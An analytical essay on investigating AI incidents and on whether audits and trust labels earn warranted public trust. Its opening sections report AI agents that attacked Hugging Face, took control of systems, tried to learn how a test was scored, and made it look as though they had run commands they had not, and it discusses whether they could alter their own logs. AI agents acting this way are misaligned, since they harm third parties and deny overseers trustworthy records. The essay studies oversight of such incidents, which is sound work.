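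*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigators' access in unusual detail. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read or had software read about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the attack and told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

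OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and ended with the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request, and most of them concerned what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned remedies would work.

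That left out why the company missed the warnings, which an air-accident investigator might ask first. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that one OpenAI team had noticed related activity in late May, another had found evidence of it on 27 June, and an outage had triggered a security incident on 5 July. The NTSB, by contrast, treated Uber's management as part of the accident in Tempe.

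OpenAI published its own report, which the outside investigators neither saw beforehand nor checked. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this 37-page report covered the events before and after the attack but omitted the exact instructions that OpenAI had given the agents. In their own 91-page report, the outside investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to a test and were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. Most journalists had reported that the agents were trying to get the answers.

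### Doubts about the evidence

OpenAI chose the records, and the choice affected the findings. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the third, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including many of the earlier ones. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during that last visit. OpenAI had originally planned only the first visit, which would have left the public with a significantly different account.

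To test how complete the final set was, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. They estimated that the set contained slightly more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also deliberately made it look as though they had run a different command from the real one. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but a skilful falsification would be harder to find. OpenAI copied the agents' messages only after some agents had gained enough control of the system to alter them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents probably did not alter the messages, but could not rule it out.

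AI agents may try to edit the records of their own actions, a problem that rarely arises with flight recorders. Investigators therefore need records that the agents cannot access, or a second source. In this case, Hugging Face's logs provided a partial check, because its account and the transcripts agree on when the agents lost access.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously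 and deceptively.

The investigators found no case in which Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using the developer's own model also made the investigation somewhat less technically independent. Another company's model could have provided a useful check by analysing a random sample of the same transcripts, though that model could share some of Sol's weaknesses.

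Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the researchers warned that relying on AI in this way could weaken the investigation. The work used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That sum excludes salaries and is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire level 1 audit. Few outside researchers could afford it, so even with a legal right to the transcripts, they might have needed the company's help to read them.

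### Was it independent?

Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They credit it for inviting outsiders at all, but consider three people and six days far from enough for the task.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This is good practice because readers at least learn whether the investigators objected.

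METR took no fee, as is its policy, but it depends on companies' goodwill for future access. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. An NTSB investigator would not need to consider whether a report might discourage future invitations.

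The investigators nevertheless think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions, and invited them back when they complained about gaps in the data. Without their investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts.

The critics are right about independence, at least by IEEE's definition. The investigators reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled the period, the data and part of what they could publish. The precedent is valuable if other companies copy the access and the frank list of limitations, but bad if they copy the terms and call the result independent. Cotra, one of the three, has said that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators voluntarily.

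### Comparing the three investigations

| | Uber | Cruise | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | NTSB | Quinn Emanuel and Exponent | METR and Redwood Research |
| Power | Could compel evidence | None of their own, but regulators had suspended the permits | None |
| Access | The car's data, company records and staff | More than 200,000 documents, 88 interviewees and the car's data | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model |
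| Funding | Public | Cruise and General Motors | No fee, but about $400,000 in OpenAI credits |
| Publication | The board decided | The company released the reports | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Time to report | 20 months from the crash | Under 4 months from the crash | 4 weeks from the agreement |

The Cruise investigators had broad access despite having no legal powers, so a company may open its files if it is under enough pressure. The NTSB did not have to rely on such pressure to investigate Uber. It could also examine the state of Arizona, which a firm working for Uber would have had less reason to criticise.

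The air-accident model did worst on speed. A developer might release several new AI models in the 20 months that the NTSB's Tempe investigation took. The NTSB partly deals with this by publishing initial facts early, and its preliminary report on Tempe appeared about two months after the crash. An investigator of AI accidents could do the same, provided readers understood how much the account might change.

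Britain plans to apply much of the air-accident model to driverless cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can enter premises and demand information after an incident. Their purpose is to reduce future risks without assigning blame or liability. They cannot determine from crash statistics alone why a car failed. However, the Secretary of State both appoints the inspectors and authorises the vehicles, so the inspectors will be less independent of the regulator than the NTSB is, which could matter if the fault lies partly in the authorisation.

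### Calls for compulsory AI investigations

METR proposed independent investigations the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. In the OpenAI case, METR received most of the transcripts and the interviews but not the main model or the training data. This helps explain why it could say much more about what the agents did than about why they were willing to do it.

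GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, calls for compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that similar incidents in future may not be reportable there. From 2028, the Illinois law will give auditors a right to relevant documents, but for annual compliance audits rather than incident investigations.

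The US federal government has moved towards faster reporting. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked a Pentagon official to design a process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

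Reporting an incident promptly does not explain why it happened. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley was leading a Senate investigation of OpenAI. Congress can demand documents, but its inquiries are political and often focus on finding someone to blame. *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency instead.

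Companies may stop looking for incidents if every incident they find triggers a compulsory investigation. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Aviation separates investigation from blame for a similar reason. The Cruise case suggests that such protection should not cover a company that leaves the worst part of an incident out of its report.

GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. That would deal with lost or altered records, but a preserved model is of limited use if nobody outside the company can test it. Investigators would also need the right to run it in a secure setting, and enough computing power to do so without asking the developer for free credits.

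## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Supporters expect independent validation to give the public good reason to trust autonomous systems. Surveys can measure how much people trust a system, and experiments can measure whether a certificate changes that trust, but neither can show whether the system is trustworthy.

### Well-placed trust

In her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of whatever they trust. She argued that people should aim to match trust to trustworthiness rather than simply to trust more, since someone who trusts a swindler would be better off trusting less. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reviews work that applies the same idea to AI systems, where trust should rest on properties such as reliability and robustness.

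Suppose two robotaxi companies operate in the same city, and one company's cars often fail to detect cyclists at night. Both companies receive a certificate, and the number of residents willing to ride with each doubles. A survey would record the same success for both, even though the added trust is warranted only for the safe company.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, doubted that audits usually help people place trust well. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that when auditors cannot examine the work itself, they check the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then rearranges its work to produce the records that auditors want to see. The public gets a reassuring report that contains little information, and when an audit fails, the usual response is to demand more audits. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". The PIP audits fit his description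 closely, since the auditors approved the written procedures of a factory that was filling implants with the wrong silicone.

The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) describes a milder case. eBay awarded sellers a trust badge that depended heavily on buyers' feedback, so a careful seller could lose it because of a courier strike. eBay switched to measures that sellers could control, such as unresolved claims and shipping times taken from tracking data. This was fairer to sellers, but the badge then depended less on what buyers said about their experience.

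Audits do not have to fail in the way Power describes. The old audits in Gujarat were close to a ritual, but the reformed ones were far more accurate. An audit can inform people when someone directly measures what is being audited and the result could be unwelcome. This only partly answers Power's criticism, because some of what auditors judge, such as a company's safety culture, has no direct measure.

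### What people say they want

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more, but that their views of it had become more negative and their trust in it remained low. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. In August, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that half of Americans were worried about AI and that the share who were angry about it had risen from 19 to 30 per cent since late 2024.

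Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 US adults with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. In the poll, 89 per cent supported requiring companies to have their most powerful AI systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators ...". The same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. Respondents were much more suspicious of rules that the industry writes for itself, which 43 per cent thought mainly benefit the companies and 9 per cent thought mainly protect the public.

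Questions like these probably overstate support, because they mention no drawback. When Gallup included one in April and May 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026). In 2025 Gallup also found that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, while only 16 per cent would let each company write its own rules.

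People may want a system tested and still not trust it after it passes. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports an early survey on the effect of passing, based on 302 people in Switzerland who matched the census by age and gender. About 71 per cent said they would be more likely to accept an AI system's decision if the system had earned a certification label, and 14 per cent said they would not. These are people's predictions about their own behaviour, which are often wrong.

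Trust in AI varies between countries and uses. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers asked, "How willing are you to trust AI", naming a particular application. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 46 per cent were willing on average, with 57 per cent in emerging economies and 39 per cent in advanced ones. Willingness was highest for healthcare, at 52 per cent.

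People in that survey also seemed to distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Some 58 per cent considered AI systems trustworthy, noticeably more than were willing to trust them. They rated technical ability more highly than safety and ethics, by 65 to 52 per cent. Independent testing might therefore increase trust most by addressing safety, since more people already accept that the systems work. KPMG, which collaborated on the study, sells audits and so has an interest in how people read the results.

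People trust self-driving cars less than AI in general. In an early 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 13 per cent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and about six in ten were afraid to. The figures cover self-driving vehicles as a group, so they don't show whether drivers would feel differently about a car that outsiders had tested.

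### Experiments with certification labels

Scharowski and colleagues' survey included an experiment with an existing badge, the Digital Trust Label, developed by a Swiss non-profit foundation. To earn it, a company must pass an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants each picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same systems again as if those systems had earned it.

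Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively. Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes (Hedges' g) of 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium. These figures compare the average change with how much individual changes varied. Measured against the spread of the original ratings, as is more usual, the rise in high-stakes trust was only about 0.3 standard deviations. The study also had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label, and participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

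de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem in three experiments by comparing separate groups of people. Some participants read about a fictional hiring program, MyJob, with a label for trustworthy AI, and others read about the same program without one. All of them answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the average was in the group with the label.

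| Experiment | Participants | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2, simple label | 232 across all groups | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2, label that lists its criteria | 232 across all groups | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3, label that lists its criteria | 846 | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The third experiment deserves the most weight because its participants were representative of the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Those in the smaller experiments were recruited through social media and personal messages and were about 28 on average. The label raised trust by about two thirds of a standard deviation and intention to use the system by about 0.4 standard deviations. It worked about equally well for high-stakes decisions about jobs and for music recommendations. This conflicts with the Swiss result, in which the label mattered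 more when the stakes were high.

Even the third experiment may overstate the effect a label would have in a shop or an app. The researchers told all participants that some AI systems have a certificate, and that the unlabelled one "has not received a certification label". Few real products include such a statement, so part of the gap between the labelled and unlabelled systems may come from suspicion of the unlabelled one. De Almeida and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check how participants understood the label.

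Labels do not always increase trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least. Studies of security badges on websites have also had inconsistent results.

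### Which certifiers people accept

In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) had 203 Germans compare certificates that differed in several ways at once. The identity of the certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness most. How often it repeated the check and which criteria it used had a moderate effect, and self-certification contributed almost nothing. If trust in the issuer matters this much, the choice of auditor affects public opinion as well as the quality of the audit.

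For high-risk uses, people also trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for its development process or for the company's management system. This suggests that a robotaxi passenger might be less reassured by TÜV SÜD's 2025 audits of Waymo after learning that the audits covered procedures.

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked each of 404 people in Britain how much they would approve of one type of certifier, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for non-governmental organisations, 4.19 for commercial third parties and 4.17 for companies that declare their own compliance. The government's lead over commercial third parties was about 0.4 standard deviations. It appeared in health and safety but not in finance or in decisions about housing and pensions.

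Outside firms did no better than companies certifying themselves, which matters because much of the auditing in this field, including the audits that Illinois will require, is done by private firms that the audited company pays. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference between the two, which would help explain why the German result is so unlike theirs. They also chose Britain partly because trust in government is low there, so the preference for public certifiers may be stronger elsewhere. People may also approve of a certifier without trusting a system more because of it.

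### A label with no audit behind it

Participants trusted MyJob, a fictional system, more when they read that a panel of experts had verified it against criteria from a European Commission expert group. Nobody had audited the system, so the experiments show that a label can raise trust even without an audit.

In the Swiss study, the label raised trust in AI for medical diagnosis, even though none of its four categories measures how often a medical program gets the diagnosis right. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed this gap and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction", one of the four categories, as its designers intended. In the survey, only 55 per cent agreed that the label dealt with their concerns about AI, so many people apparently trusted a labelled system more without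 thinking that the label covered those concerns.

How much extra trust a certificate deserves depends on how many faults the auditors would have caught. If thorough and careless auditors issue the same certificate, most users will respond to both the same way. A company that mainly wants the public's trust then has an incentive to buy the cheaper audit.

Weak labels can also hurt careful companies whose systems have no label. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues showed all participants the same additional AI system, which had no label. Participants who had already seen a labelled system rated the unlabelled system's competence 0.30 points lower than those who had not, and their intention to use it was 0.29 points lower. These effects are small, but if a labelled system gains this advantage from a shallow audit, a safer competitor may have to buy the same audit to keep its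 customers.

A certifier's reputation could solve this if people knew how often each certifier had passed a faulty system, but hardly anyone publishes that. TÜV Rheinland was a large, established certifier when it approved PIP's quality system. Wischnewski and colleagues' finding that people respond to issuers they trust therefore does not solve the problem, because that trust can be misplaced too.

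### When a certified system fails

Experience might correct misplaced trust. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI program to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, they trusted a certified program more than an uncertified one, with average scores of 3.53 and 3.19. They were also slightly less vigilant with the certified program. After using it, certification no longer had a direct effect on their trust, which depended most on how reliable the program had been.

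When a certified program performed badly, it disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment reduced their trust. This result is not enough to support a general rule that certified systems lose more trust when they fail. The summary omits the size of the loss, which occurred only through disappointed expectations, and a steeper fall is partly expected when trust starts higher. The result also does not establish that people ended up trusting a bad certified program less than a bad uncertified one.

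OwnYourAI also reports that people using an unreliable program followed its correct advice more often if it had a certificate. A certificate can therefore stop users from dismissing all of an imperfect system's advice, but it doesn't show them which advice is correct.

People in this experiment corrected their trust in the unreliable program because it made mistakes while they were using it. Even dangerous robotaxis crash too rarely for most passengers to experience a crash, so a certificate could lead passengers to keep trusting them until a serious accident made the news.

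Surveys after the 737 MAX crashes give some idea of how the public reacts when a certified system fails. In spring 2019, the investment bank Barclays found that nearly half of flyers would wait at least a year before boarding the aircraft once it returned to service. In December, according to the New York Times, Boeing's own research found that 40 per cent of regular flyers were unwilling to fly on it. The questions differed, so the lower figure does not show that trust had begun to recover. There was also no uncertified airliner for comparison, so the surveys cannot show whether FAA approval made the loss of trust worse.

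Uncertified systems lose trust as well. AAA found that the share of US drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in spring 2018, after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg and a driver died in a Tesla with its driver-assistance system on. The question covered fully self-driving vehicles in general, so other developers presumably lost some public trust over crashes they had not caused. An audit showing which companies had avoided the same fault might have preserved trust in those companies, if people had believed the audit.

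### Publishing findings, limits and failures

Publishing what the auditors found would let people respond to the findings instead of the badge. Illinois will require developers to release redacted audit reports. O'Neill was cautious about this kind of remedy. She argued that openness can just give people more information than they can sort or assess, and that people need to be able to check what they are told to place trust well.

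*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of disclosure. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. The researchers varied how many systems were bad and how much participants could find out about each. Some saw no information, some saw an accuracy score, and one group saw both an accuracy score and a score for the quality of the system's data.

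Without any information about the systems, people handed over too few decisions when bad systems were rare and too many when they were common. With the accuracy score alone, they avoided bad systems much more often. This improved their results enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though the score helped less when most systems were bad. People did not hand over more decisions overall, so in O'Neill's terms the score made trust better placed without increasing it, as a good audit report should.

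People with complete information, who saw both scores, avoided the bad systems but handed only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. As a result, they earned about 20 per cent less than they would have by handing over every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason. They conclude that disclosure should give people information they can act on, and need not be complete.

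The scores in this experiment were accurate, and participants had no reason to doubt them. A real company can choose a flattering test or leave out its worst result, as Cruise did when it omitted from its crash reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An auditor could help most by confirming that the published figures are accurate and cover the conditions that matter. A short statement of a diagnostic program's error rate on patients like a particular hospital's might then be more useful than a badge.

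Grades are another way to report bad news. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with either no label or a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Trust, intention to use the product and the price people thought it was worth all rose with the grade. People rated unlabelled products about the same as those with the medium grade. Under a scheme that only awards badges for passing, a product that failed its audit has no label, so buyers who have heard nothing else may assume that it is average. A published low grade would correct them, but companies that expected one would avoid a voluntary scheme, as some makers of eye-disease programs may have done when researchers invited them to join the English test.

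*Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people lost trust in an automated system after seeing it make mistakes, unless someone explained why it might make them. The explanation preserved trust even when that trust was unwarranted. A company could therefore publish a frank and plausible account of an accident and regain the public's trust without fixing the fault. Readers of that account would need to know whether anyone had tested the correction, which is what NHTSA is asking about Waymo and school buses.

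None of these experiments gave people a real audit report. A direct test would take several systems of known quality, have some auditors examine them thoroughly and others superficially, and show separate groups of the public a badge, a grade or a summary of the findings. Researchers could then count how often each group chose a good system over a bad one. If a summary raised trust in every system equally, it would be no better than the badge.

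### Stated trust and actual use

Most of these results concern what people say. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66 per cent of people used AI at least every few months but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 per cent used it without being willing to trust it. The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, which means differences in trust account for about 23 per cent of the variation in use. Rutgers likewise found that worry was nearly as common among daily users of AI as among Americans in general.

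People may rely on a system they distrust because their employer requires it, it is convenient, or they have no alternative. For example, job applicants cannot refuse to let MyJob read their application without giving up their chance at the job. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* treats trust and reliance as separate for this reason, and discusses cases of "reliance without trust". People can also trust a system they cannot use, such as robotaxis when their city has none.

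High robotaxi ridership is therefore weak evidence that passengers consider the cars safe, and still weaker evidence that an audit persuaded them. A company could measure an audit's effect on behaviour by showing a summary to a random half of the people who open its app and comparing how many in each half book a ride. It would also have to test a summary of an unfavourable audit, because if bookings rose whatever the auditors found, the summary would be working only as advertising.
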